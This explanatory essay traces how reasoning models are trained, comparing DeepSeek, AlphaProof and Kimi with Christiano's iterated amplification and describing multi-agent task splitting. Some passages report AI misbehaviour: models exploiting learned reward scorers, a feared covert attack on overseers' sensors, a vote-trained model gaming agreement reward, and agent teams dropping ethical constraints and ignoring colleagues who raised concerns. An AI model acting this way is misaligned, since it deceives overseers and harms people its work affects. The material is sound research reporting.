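The method was difficult to scale, partly because the number of possible continuations of a text grows far faster than the number of positions in a board game. DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each point in the tree, but the model could then get stuck on solutions that were only locally good. The search also used a value model to guide every step, so the whole cycle depended on that model's accuracy, and DeepSeek found it hard to train one that could judge partial solutions finely enough.

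DeepSeek had similar problems with process reward models, which score each step of a solution. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Labels produced by models may be unreliable, and labels produced by people are too expensive at scale. The model being trained also learns to exploit the scorer. Step scores did help to choose among finished answers, and tree search with an already trained value model could improve performance at run time, but DeepSeek could not use either method to drive repeated improvement in training.

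Google DeepMind's AlphaProof succeeded with AlphaZero-style search in a setting without most of these obstacles. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, trained it to write proofs in Lean, a formal language with a program that checks every logical step. A prover in Lean issues commands called tactics, each of which is a well-defined step. Lean either rejects the tactic or shows exactly what remains to be proved.

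AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters. It proposes tactics and estimates how many more the proof will need, and a tree search uses both outputs to decide which lines to explore. Each tactic subtracts one point from the score, which favours short proofs. When a tactic splits a goal into subgoals, AlphaProof has to prove all of them, and the longest branch determines the score. If two subgoals need three and five more tactics, the score is −5, not −8. Hubert and colleagues chose this rule because it encourages splits into parts of similar difficulty.

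AlphaProof's network first learned from 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, and then from about 300,000 steps in human-written proofs. Reinforcement learning required many more problems than people had written in Lean, so a language model translated about a million problems in ordinary language into some 80 million formal ones. Mistranslations were still useful because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove the resulting statements.

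AlphaProof solved more problems when it searched longer. On past International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems, excluding geometry, it solved 33.2% with two minutes per problem on one of Google's AI chips and 43.7% with 12 hours. For the hardest problems, it generated variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and continued its reinforcement learning on those. Spending 500 chip-days per problem on this training raised the share solved to 58.3%.

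AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 IMO, including the hardest, after experts translated them into Lean by hand. Each solution took two to three days of problem-specific training. AlphaProof and a separate geometry system together scored 28 out of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. These results support DeepSeek's diagnosis. Tree search can drive learning when an exact checker defines the steps and their consequences, but ordinary written reasoning has no such checker.

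### Several attempts at run time

Reasoning models can also use a simpler kind of search after training, in which they write many independent solutions to the same problem and a program picks one. If the solutions end in short answers, the program can take a majority vote. Voting among 64 samples raised o1's AIME score from 74% to 83%. When OpenAI instead ranked 1,000 samples with a learned scoring function, o1 reached 93%. Voting raised R1's score from 79.8% to 86.7%.

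Voting was an old technique by then. It raised the score of Minerva, an earlier language model, from 33.6% to 50.3% on a set of mathematics problems, with the gains levelling off before 100 samples (Stanford lecture slides, 2026). Voting cannot replace training. With 64 samples, it raised GPT-4o's score on AIME only from 9.3% to 13.4%. DeepSeek's explanation is that independent samples do not build on one another, so a model that cannot correct itself mostly repeats its mistakes.

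R1 uses extra computation to write a single long chain of thought, which is longer for harder problems. On a set of mathematics contest problems from 2024, it used fewer than 7,000 tokens on simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. It averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning and solved 61.8% of the problems, while GPT-4o averaged 711 tokens and solved 24.7%.

Programming requires another way to choose among a model's answers, because two correct programs rarely look the same. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming. The system wrote many candidate programs for each problem and submitted 50, the most the rules allowed. It chose them using the public tests, tests the model had written, and a learned scoring function. It scored 213 points, while random choice would have scored about 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem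 and no selection, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold.

### The recipe in 2026

R1 could not use tools such as a search engine or a calculator, and DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each attempt took too long to evaluate. By 2026 DeepSeek had changed its methods considerably. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models that can handle a million tokens of text at once, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek judged that the larger model trailed the best closed models in reasoning by about three to six months.

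DeepSeek now first trains separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and following instructions, instead of training one model on everything at once. Each specialist learns to imitate good examples in its area, then continues training with GRPO. DeepSeek also trains specialists for different levels of reasoning effort, with different penalties for length, so that users can choose between quick answers and long deliberation.

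It then combines more than ten specialists into one model by on-policy distillation. The new model, the student, writes its own attempts. At each point in the text, the specialists, acting as teachers, supply the probabilities they would give to every possible next token, and the student moves its own probabilities towards theirs. The student minimises

L(θ) = Σ wᵢ D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_Eᵢ)

where π_θ is the student, π_Eᵢ is specialist i, and wᵢ is that specialist's weight. D_KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the specialist's. The student trains on text it wrote itself, whereas in trace distillation it would copy text written by the teacher. It therefore gets guidance in situations that its own mistakes lead to.

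This step replaced the mixed reinforcement learning used to train DeepSeek's previous model. DeepSeek's reason was that training on many kinds of reward at once often makes a model worse at some of them, as does directly merging the specialists' parameters. Researchers are studying how well the combined model copes with new tasks, including in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026).

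DeepSeek also changed how it grades answers. It still uses rules and tests where they work, but for tasks that are hard to verify, it has replaced the conventional reward model, which outputs only a number, with a generative reward model that reasons about an answer using a written list of criteria. The model being trained does this grading itself, and reinforcement learning improves both its grading and its answers. DeepSeek reports that this needs only a small, varied set of human annotations and calls the scoring highly robust. In the R1 paper, however, it had warned that a reward assigned by a model becomes easier to exploit as training continues.

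Training on agent tasks also required new infrastructure, because an agent has to run programs and see what happens. DeepSeek built a platform of sandboxes, computing environments in which a model can act without affecting anything outside. A single cluster runs hundreds of thousands of them at once. When the model uses tools, it keeps its reasoning from the entire conversation, whereas DeepSeek's previous model discarded it whenever the user sent a new message.

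Long tasks can also bias training in ways that short ones do not. DeepSeek's scheduler may interrupt any job to make room for a more urgent one. If the system restarted interrupted answers from the beginning, short answers would be more likely to finish, and the model would learn to write shorter answers. DeepSeek instead saves each token as the model produces it and resumes from the last one saved.

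### Christiano's unaligned benchmark

In March 2018 Christiano described a possibly unaligned system as a benchmark that his own approach would have to nearly match in performance. He was not forecasting what any laboratory would build.

The benchmark has three parts, which developers train in parallel. A policy and a value function learn roughly as they do in AlphaZero. A generative model learns to predict sequences of the AI's actions and observations, so that the search can simulate an action's consequences. A reward function learns to predict the scores that people give to such sequences, and people score the ones the system rates most promising. In use, the system still searches before it acts.

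| | Christiano's benchmark | DeepSeek-R1 | AlphaProof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the predictive model | Simulates the results of actions | Becomes the policy | Becomes the policy and value function |
| Main source of reward | Predicted human scores | Automatic marking | Lean |
| Tree search | In training and in use | None | In training and in use |

Christiano correctly identified the main ingredients, a large predictive model and reinforcement learning against a reward. He also foresaw the weakness of learned rewards, expecting the system to find sequences of actions that people would score highly despite their bad results. R1's helpfulness reward failed in a similar but much milder way. AlphaProof uses the search he described almost unchanged, but Lean provides the reward and the consequences of each move, so AlphaProof needs neither human scores nor a simulated world.

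His largest omission was the predictive model's contribution. In the benchmark, this model learns from the AI's own experience, and the policy starts untrained. In R1, the predictive model was a base model trained on human writing. It became the policy, which could therefore already solve 15.6% of the AIME problems before reinforcement learning began. He also gave automatic marking no role in the benchmark, where the entire reward comes from human judgement.

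The lack of tree search also affects Christiano's safety argument. He feared that a powerful search at run time would examine long sequences of actions and pick ones that only looked good, including covert attacks on the sensors people relied on. R1 runs no such search, but its training compares 16 attempts at a time and strengthens whichever score best, so any habit that earns an undeserved reward can become part of the model.

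## Is a reasoning model an amplify-then-distill loop?

A reasoning model is an amplify-then-distill loop in a loose sense, because it makes many calls to a network to reach a better answer, and training then changes the network so that it does better next time. It fits the 2018 proposal less well, because an outside check determines what the model learns, and the model keeps reasoning at length instead of learning to answer immediately.

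### Matching the parts

A language model runs its network once for each token it writes, so a long chain of thought takes thousands of calls to the same network, each building on the text so far. Christiano suggested amplifying a policy in much the same way, by applying it many times to a workspace of notes.

A model's answers improve when it writes out its reasoning first, even without extra training. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) tested PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. PaLM solved 17.9% of them when it had to answer immediately and 56.5% when it wrote out its reasoning first.

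Reinforcement learning then serves as the distillation step. It makes successful chains of thought more likely, so the next round of attempts starts from a better policy and provides a better training target. Each round trains the policy toward its own improved output, as in AlphaGo Zero.

| | Iterated amplification | AlphaGo Zero | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplified system | A person with copies of the model | The network with tree search | The model with a long chain of thought |
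| Training target | The combined answer | The search's move probabilities and the winner | Attempts that reached the right answer |
| Standard of success | The person's way of combining answers | The rules of Go | Known answers and tests |
| Finished system | A model that answers in one go | The network, still with search | A model that still reasons at length |

### Two early versions of the loop

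Researchers built simple loops of this kind two years before o1. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, took a 6-billion-parameter model called GPT-J, a few worked examples and a large set of questions with known answers. Their method has four steps:

1. The model writes reasoning and an answer for every question.
2. A program keeps only the attempts that reached the right answer.
3. For each failed question, the model sees the right answer as a hint and writes reasoning that leads to it. The training data leave the hint out.
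4. Training starts again from the original model, using the reasoning kept so far, and the improved model goes back to step 1.

On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, accuracy rose from 36.6% to 72.5%. GPT-J trained to give the answers directly reached 60.0%.

Zelikman and colleagues named expert iteration as an inspiration, and they also showed how close their loop is to reinforcement learning. The direction that most quickly raises a model's accuracy is

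∇J = average of 1[answer is right] × ∇ log π(reasoning, answer)

where J is the accuracy, the average runs over the model's own attempts, and the bracket equals 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Wrong attempts drop out, so following this gradient means imitating one's own correct attempts. STaR approximates it. GRPO, the algorithm behind R1, also pushes down the attempts that did worse than average.

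When the model learned without hints in the arithmetic experiments, it stayed poor at adding numbers of a given length until it was good at numbers one digit shorter. Christiano and colleagues describe a similar progression in amplification. The model first copies the simple answers that the person can give alone. The person then uses those to build slightly harder answers, which the model learns in turn.

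STaR's dependence on known answers also limited it. Without hints, the loop eventually stopped solving new problems because it learned nothing from the questions it failed. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not improve this way even on arithmetic. The loop could also keep bad reasoning, since a guess among five choices is right about 20% of the time. When the researchers sampled more randomly to collect more right answers, more of those answers came from faulty reasoning, and the model's written arithmetic became meaningless.

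Huang and colleagues did without the known answers. PaLM wrote 32 solutions to each training question, and the most common answer was treated as correct. In one of their examples, a family orders a $10 appetiser and four $20 main courses, then tips 20%. Two solutions give $108, and a third leaves out the appetiser and gives $96. $108 is the most common answer, so both solutions that reached it become training data.

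| PaLM on GSM8K | Before training | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 17.9% | 32.2% |
| One chain of thought | 56.5% | 73.5% |
| Vote among many chains | 74.4% | 82.1% |

This is very close to Cotra's loop with the person removed. After one round, a single attempt by the trained model was nearly as accurate as the original model's vote, and a vote among the trained model's attempts was more accurate than either. The trained model needed only 5 attempts to beat the original's vote among 32. Some of the training data gave the chosen answer without reasoning, which is distillation in the 2018 sense. The model's immediate answers improved as a result, but they were still less than half as accurate as its answers with reasoning.

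### The loop as a ladder of models

In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord described how a developer might run the loop on a large scale. A developer can devote inference, the computation a model uses to produce answers, to users' questions or to training a better model. Ord considered the second option and called the method iterated distillation and amplification, citing Christiano.

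In this scheme, a model such as GPT-4o is M₀. The developer amplifies M₀ by having it reason at length, as o1 and R1 do, and then trains M₁ to produce the same final answers without the hidden reasoning. M₁ is better than M₀ but takes the same amount of compute to run. Amplifying M₁ gives the training targets for M₂, and the process repeats. AlphaGo Zero went through about 1,160 rounds of amplification and distillation, counting one round for every 25,000 of its 29 million practice games.

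Ord thought it "not at all clear" that this would work for language models. Progress might level off quickly, each round might take too long, or each new model might need many more parameters to absorb what the last one worked out slowly. A revised version later in 2025, GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, added as a reason for doubt that nobody had yet seen a laboratory use the method successfully on language models. By then o1 had been available for a year, but Ord was treating o1 and R1 as examples of the amplified system. The missing step was distillation, which turns slow answers into fast ones.

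The writer Gwern thought OpenAI was already doing something similar. In a January 2025 comment on the post *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, Gwern argued that o1 mattered largely as a source of training data for its successor, o3. Whenever o1 eventually reached a right answer, OpenAI could cut out the dead ends and leave "a clean transcript to train a more refined intuition". Gwern expected a loop, reasoning that extra search helps immediately but its gains soon level off, and then only a better model can improve the search.

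Gwern was inferring this from outside OpenAI, and acknowledged that the gains might be a one-off. DeepSeek did publish a similar step, in which it retrained R1's base model on correct samples from an improved model, much as STaR does. Developers also train other models on such reasoning. But these samples are cleaned-up transcripts that still include the reasoning, so a model trained on them learns to reason more directly rather than to skip the reasoning.

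### Reasoning grew longer

In every round of Cotra's loop, distillation makes the slow system fast again. Reinforcement learning on chains of thought has no such step, and R1-Zero's chains grew much longer during training. Ord estimated in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that training let one Anthropic model make good use of chains up to 30 times as long, and that most of its improvement came from the longer chains.

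The amplifier is also different. AlphaGo Zero's tree search is a fixed procedure that programmers wrote, and training improves only the network that guides it. A reasoning model has no such separate procedure, so training improves the chain of thought itself.

The amplified system is therefore more accurately described as the model together with several attempts and a checker. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 40% of its attempts. The attempts that pass the checker are all correct, so they form a better policy than the model's own, and the weight update moves the model towards that policy. This closely matches expert iteration. It also makes the checker part of the amplifier, whereas Christiano and colleagues wanted the amplifier to work without one.

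In iterated amplification, as proposed in 2018, the model learns the goal from how a person combines answers, at the same time as it learns to be competent. The proposal contrasted this with specifying a reward and then training a capable agent to maximise it. R1-Zero's training on mathematics follows the reward approach, since the correct answers are fixed in advance and no person combines answers.

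### A vote and a checker

A small calculation shows how much the loop's accuracy depends on the checker. In it, a model answers a question with two possible answers, and each attempt is independently correct with probability p. Amplification consists of five attempts. Distillation is perfect, so after each round a single attempt is as accurate as the amplified system was.

If the system takes a majority vote, it is right whenever at least three of the five attempts are right:

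V(p) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If it has a checker that recognises the right answer, one correct attempt is enough:

C(p) = 1 − (1 − p)⁵

| Starting accuracy | One vote | Two rounds of voting | Three rounds of voting | One round with a checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 81% | 95% | 99% |
| 40% | 32% | 19% | 5% | 92% |

Voting pushes the model's accuracy further from 50%, so a model that starts at 60% climbs towards 100%, and one that starts at 40% becomes confidently wrong. Nothing inside the loop shows which is happening. With a checker, accuracy rises from any starting point above zero.

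The 50% threshold applies only when there are two answers. More generally, voting works when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that voting can succeed even when a model is right only 30% of the time, if its errors are scattered. If seven wrong answers get 10% each, the right answer is still the most common. Checking final answers is less reliable on two-answer questions, because a blind guess passes half the time. Zelikman and colleagues warned that such questions would fill STaR's training data with poor reasoning.

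*SeRL* (2025), which proposes a method of training on votes, describes the same difference in terms of targets. Training on votes teaches a model to solve in one attempt the problems it could already solve by majority vote over many attempts, while training with a checker extends this to problems it could already solve in at least one of many attempts. The checker's target is higher whenever a model occasionally finds the right answer but usually gets something else.

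### The Go network with no score

Yudkowsky made this objection to amplification in March 2018, with a thought experiment about Go. In it, a neural network chooses somewhat better moves if it runs for longer. A naive designer trains a second network to jump straight to the state that the first reaches after 100 steps. The designer then continues from that state for another 200 steps, trains a network to jump to that result, and repeats. Since the original network was trying to win at Go, the designer expects each successor to try to win and to be better at it.

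Yudkowsky thought this would fail because running the network for longer helps only up to a point, and the setup has no outside measure of whether the moves are improving. In the critique that MIRI published, he wrote that the network "has only whatever opinion it converges to" as a guide to how well it is doing. AlphaGo Zero avoids this problem because its search works towards a precise definition of winning.

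Christiano agreed that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time. He did not think this was a strong objection, because he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each of them had only a short time. In terms of the vote, he was betting that people start on the right side of the threshold for the questions that matter. Yudkowsky accepted something like this for a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano, but doubted it for the system Christiano had described, in which each copy works for a day and may be less capable than an average person.

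Christiano's concession that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than amplification in general is about the same gap. A commenter on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* suggested that amplification has some grounding too, since at the bottom of the process a person answers simple questions without consulting copies. The reply was that this is true when people supply the training data, but not when copies simulate the process among themselves. The toy experiments of 2018 partly answered the worry about stability, but only for a rule of splitting and combining that was known to be correct.

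### Training on votes alone

Language models have since provided a real counterpart to Yudkowsky's Go network. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and each solution was rewarded solely for matching the majority answer.

At first this worked about as well as training on true answers, and on two of three sets of mathematics problems the best model matched one trained on them. On the third and largest set, accuracy on new problems peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward for agreement jumped. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to every question, which earns the full reward for agreement. The researchers suggested stopping training early and using a small set of problems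 with known answers to decide when, which reintroduces an outside check.

A smaller model in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) failed in a stranger way. It correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a physics question. All its attempts gave the same answer, so they all earned the reward.

However, the two-answer calculation is too pessimistic about votes in one respect, because it treats each question separately. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a result of this kind, that rewarding the majority answer to a question drives the model towards whichever answer it already favours. Real training updates one set of weights using hundreds of questions at once. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found that less than 1% of the change in the model's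 output on a question came from that question, and the rest came from the others.

Wrong majority votes therefore do little harm if their errors push the model in unrelated directions. In the first batch of one training run, the majority was wrong on 76 questions, but the full batch's update made the right answer more likely on 82% of them. Among the hardest test problems, 66 began with a wrong majority. After 20 training steps, the majority was correct on 13 of these, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce.

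Errors that share a pattern do not cancel out. When the researchers reversed about 30% of the correct labels at random, the expected update kept its direction. When they reversed about the same share using a rule based on answer length, the expected update pointed slightly away from the correct direction. A mistaken belief that affects many questions would act more like the length-based errors than the random ones.

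True answers also remained the better reward, mostly for accuracy over many attempts. On a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, 20 steps of training on votes raised single-attempt accuracy by 23.7 percentage points, and training on true answers raised it by 26.2. Training on votes raised the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 attempts by only 2.6 points, compared with 9.9 for true answers. Training on votes had mainly taught the model to give its majority answer on the first attempt, as one would expect from *SeRL*.

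### Which sense of the phrase fits

A distinction Christiano drew in 2017 helps settle whether a reasoning model is an amplify-then-distill loop. An ordinary reinforcement learner optimises a reward function, whereas AlphaGo Zero, as he described it, takes a procedure for improving a policy and converges on a policy that the procedure can no longer improve. He hoped that an aligned improvement procedure would remove the need to write down a reward function.

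A reasoning model trained on verifiable rewards is an amplify-then-distill loop in the same sense as expert iteration. Sampling many attempts and checking them produces something better than the model's usual answer, and training moves the model towards it. Christiano uses the terms broadly enough to cover this. But the improvement procedure relies on a reward function, which accounts for most of what the procedure can achieve beyond taking a vote among the attempts. Reasoning models are not amplify-then-distill loops if the phrase means a loop whose goal comes from a person's way of combining answers, or one that turns slow reasoning into a fast answer.

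The success of reasoning models is therefore weak evidence that iterated amplification would have worked. Training on votes comes closer to testing a loop with no outside score, and its gains were real but less secure. It still leaves out the person Christiano was relying on to keep the loop working toward the right goal.

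## Who breaks problems into parts now?

Models now choose how to break problems into parts. In the 2018 plan, a person made that choice, because the person's questions and way of combining the answers were supposed to teach the model what its users wanted.

### The planned division of labour

Christiano and colleagues illustrated the plan with a choice between two designs for a city's public transport. A model trained to copy human opinions of such designs would copy the mistakes in them as well. A model trained on how transit systems actually turn out would have to wait ten years for each new result. In amplification, the person puts smaller questions to copies of the model:

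- Which design is more useful? One copy might work out which routes and groups of passengers each design serves badly, another how many people will travel, and another how often the system will be out of service.
- Which design costs more? Copies can find comparable projects, estimate the costs of construction and maintenance, and describe the disruption to the city.
- What could go wrong with each design?

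The person then weighs the answers, deciding, for example, which risks are acceptable and how to balance present costs against future ones. These decisions are partly value judgements, which the model was meant to learn in the process.

The person does not have to divide the task well. If ten copies working together do only 10% better than one copy alone, their answer is still a better training target than the model's own. The copies can also work one after another, so the task doesn't need parts that can be done at the same time. Christiano and colleagues expected copies to be easier to organise than people, because each copy is trained only to solve the problem in front of it and nobody would have to manage "incentives, politics, or conflicting preferences".

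Learning to stand in for the person, as the second model does, is easier than learning to do the whole task. But the second model has to keep learning throughout training, because the person's next question depends on the main model's last answer, and those answers keep changing.

According to an appendix to the paper, developers with an external measure of quality "wouldn't need a human to propose this kind of decomposition" and could let an AI search for whatever worked best. The choice between transit systems has no such measure, but the mathematics and programming problems that DeepSeek used to train R1 do, so training R1 on them without a person to break them into parts fits the 2018 reasoning.

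### The 2018 experiment

In Christiano and colleagues' five toy problems, the program standing in for the person already had instructions for splitting each kind of question into parts.

| Problem | What the model has to find | Queries to the program |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an item ends up after up to 63 repeats of the same shuffle | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | The value of a variable defined through other variables | 6,000 |
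| Union find | The label shared by a group of connected points | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all inputs that match a pattern | 10,000 |

Suppose the question is where item 5 ends up after 40 repeats of a shuffle. The program first gives the model the subquestion of where item 5 ends up after 20 repeats. If the model answers 31, the next subquestion is where item 31 ends up after another 20 repeats, and its answer is also the answer to the original question. The model answers each subquestion in a single step, using what it has learned so far. For basic facts, such as where one shuffle sends an item, the program gets the correct answer directly from the problem's data.

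The researchers began with problems of size 8 and increased the size, up to 64, whenever the model predicted at least 85% of the answers in its own training data. They used a similar progression for the comparison model, which learned from correct answers.

With at most 24,000 queries per problem, the model learned almost as quickly as the comparison model did from tens of millions of correct answers. Producing one training answer took between 3 and 10 calls to each of the two models, and the main model trained on each answer about ten times. Producing the data therefore took about as much computation as learning from it, which roughly doubled the computation per question.

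This was evidence that a model can learn stably from targets built out of its own answers, even with no outside reward. It was weak evidence about how many examples the method would need, because the rules for splitting problems were short and exact. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need far more examples, and perhaps a high-quality language model just to predict what the person would do.

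"Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" says its experiment left open whether people can split interesting tasks into parts and whether a model can learn messy ways of splitting them. A program could compute the answer to every problem in the experiment, but the method is meant for tasks whose answers no program can compute. The training questions also already covered the subquestions the program would ask when splitting a problem. For a real task, the designers would have to ensure that coverage themselves.

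### Summarising whole books

A team at OpenAI that Christiano helped to manage ran the main later trial with people. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise entire novels. A fixed rule cut each book into passages. The model summarised every passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the book.

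People wrote example summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of its summaries to supply a reward for reinforcement learning. To judge a summary near the top of the tree, they had to read only the shorter summaries below it. Without the tree, they would have had to read a whole book for each judgement, and Wu and colleagues estimated that each example would have cost over 50 times as much to collect.

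The final test used 40 popular books published in 2020, which the model could not have seen. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries out of 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, scores that some human summaries also received. The model's average was still well below the human average, and many of its summaries read like lists of events.

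Splitting the books caused some of the errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues thought that training a model to choose the splits might fix some of these mistakes. They doubted it would help when a theme such as growing resentment is conveyed through many small details, each too minor to include in a chapter summary. Mistakes in lower-level summaries also accumulated in the higher-level ones.

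The project filled one gap in the 2018 experiment by having people supply the training signal at every level. But people did not choose how to divide each book, and Wu and colleagues left out the last distillation step, training a single model to go straight from book to summary. That step would have required a model that could read a whole book at once, but theirs could read only 2,048 tokens. DeepSeek-V4 can read a million, which is enough for almost any novel.

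### Splitting inside one chain of thought

A reasoning model plans as it writes. It can learn to do this without being shown how to divide a problem or scored on its individual steps, as R1-Zero did. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes breaking complex problems into multi-step plans as a growing ability of leading models.

Planning in one chain of thought avoids the mistake about the heroine's hand because each step can draw on everything before it, whereas amplification sends each subquestion to a separate copy of the model with little other context. But a single chain of thought has limited room, and its steps must run one after another, so developers returned to separate copies for tasks such as searching hundreds of web pages.

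### Handing parts to other agents

In June 2025, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* described a system for answering research questions. A lead agent plans in its chain of thought, gives subagents separate questions to investigate, reads their findings and decides whether to create more subagents. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system did 90.2% better on Anthropic's internal tests than Opus 4 working alone. For example, it could name the board members of every information-technology company in the S&P 500, which the single agent failed to do.

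Much of the advantage came from using more tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic reported that such systems use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. It also considered them a poor fit for work with many dependencies between the parts, including most programming at the time.

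People still helped decide how problems were split, but they did it by writing instructions once instead of splitting each question themselves. Early versions of Anthropic's system launched 50 subagents for simple queries. When the lead agent gave vague instructions to research a semiconductor shortage, one subagent studied the 2021 crisis in car chips while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic's engineers studied how skilled people do research and wrote those habits into the prompts, along with rules such as using one agent for a simple fact and more than ten for complex research.

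Moonshot instead trained the splitting. In its "agent swarm", an orchestrator learns through reinforcement learning when to create subagents and what to ask them. The subagents are fixed earlier versions of the model, so the arrangement looks much like Cotra's loop with the orchestrator in the person's place. Moonshot kept the subagents fixed because a correct final answer does not prove that every subagent did well, and a wrong one does not prove that they all failed. The orchestrator's reward is

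r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf

where r_perf measures the quality of the final result. The orchestrator tended to fall back on doing everything alone, so r_parallel pays it for creating subagents. It could then earn reward by creating crowds of pointless ones, so r_finish pays for subtasks that the subagents complete. Moonshot reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, leaving only the final result.

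Moonshot also limited the number of steps, counting only the slowest subagent in each group. If the orchestrator takes one step to launch three subagents that need 4, 6 and 20 steps, the group counts as 21 steps. An even split of 10 steps each would count as 11, so the limit favours balanced divisions, as AlphaProof's scoring rule does.

The swarm raised K2.5's score on BrowseComp from 60.6% to 78.4%. But K2.5 reached 74.9% as a single agent when it discarded old material as its context filled up, so it could get most of the gain on this test without splitting the problem into parts. The gain in speed is clearer. On WideSearch, a test of gathering many facts at once, the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast as the single agent, and the best score rose from 72.7% to 79.0%.

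The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found no other company that had publicly disclosed training its orchestrator this way. It also reports that Moonshot's next version, K2.6, can run up to 300 subagents over 4,000 steps, compared with 100 subagents and 1,500 steps for K2.5.

A third design is even closer to the 2018 paper, where a person could split a question about a long document while seeing only small pieces of it. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) stores the user's text outside the model, as a variable in a programming environment. The model writes code that inspects the text, splits it and calls a language model on the pieces, as many times as a loop requires. With deeper recursion, those calls can split their own pieces.

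One of their tests asks about pairs of entries in a long list. The list fits easily in GPT-5's context window, but the number of pairs is very large.

| Setup | GPT-5 | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Code, but no calls to other copies | 43.9 | 17.3 |
| One level of calls | 58.0 | 23.1 |
| Two levels | 65.5 | 19.0 |
| Three levels | 76.0 | 21.1 |

GPT-5, which called the smaller GPT-5-mini for the pieces, improved with every level of recursion. Qwen3-Coder, an open model, did not improve beyond one level. Zhang and colleagues traced this to syntax errors, which spread when the called copies also had to write code. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the core experiments with two other open models and found that deeper recursion led to redundant calls and a sharp increase in token use.

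Human advice on splitting problems also remained valuable, because a strong model that can delegate does not always do it well. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% alone and 50.6% when it could call copies of itself. When the researchers added hints about how to divide the problems, it solved 65.6%. In mathematics, calling copies without hints cut its score from 26.0% to 5.6%, while calling them with hints raised it to 32.0%.

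Researchers are now trying to train models to break problems into parts. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach one model when to delegate to copies of itself, how to specify the subtasks and how to combine the results. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that a program can check the final answer, but the subtasks the model invents have no known answers, a difficulty that would have been familiar in 2018. They train the model to write criteria for judging its own subtasks, and report that learning to judge them also makes it better at solving them.

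### Whether the safety purpose came back too

Decomposition has come back, but in a different role.

| System | What chooses the parts | How it learned to choose | Splitting in the finished system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 experiment | A program, and a model that predicts it | Imitation of the program | No |
| Book summaries | A fixed rule | No learning | Yes |
| Anthropic's research system | The lead agent | General training and detailed prompts | Yes |
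| Kimi K2.5 | The orchestrator | Reinforcement learning on results | Yes |
| Recursive language models | The model, through code | Mostly prompts | Yes |

In the 2018 proposals, splitting problems into parts was a way to produce training data and pass the person's goals on to the model. The finished model did not need to split problems. Newer systems split tasks while they work, and their developers have them do this to save time, handle longer inputs and get better results. Anthropic's prompts pass on people's good research habits, but not their judgements about what is worth doing.

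A weaker hope is that copies of a well-behaved model will behave well together. Shen, Zhu and colleagues tested this in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (2026), using 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethical ones. Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents met the business goals better than a single agent did but followed Anthropic's published principles less closely. Part of the cause was that managers split the work into narrow subtasks, and ethical constraints that they did not write into the instructions tended to disappear. When some agents raised concerns by email, the others ignored them and then stopped writing to them.

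When Shen and colleagues switched to the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the difference nearly disappeared on two of three kinds of task and stayed the same size on the third. They found no such general difference for the two OpenAI models they tried.

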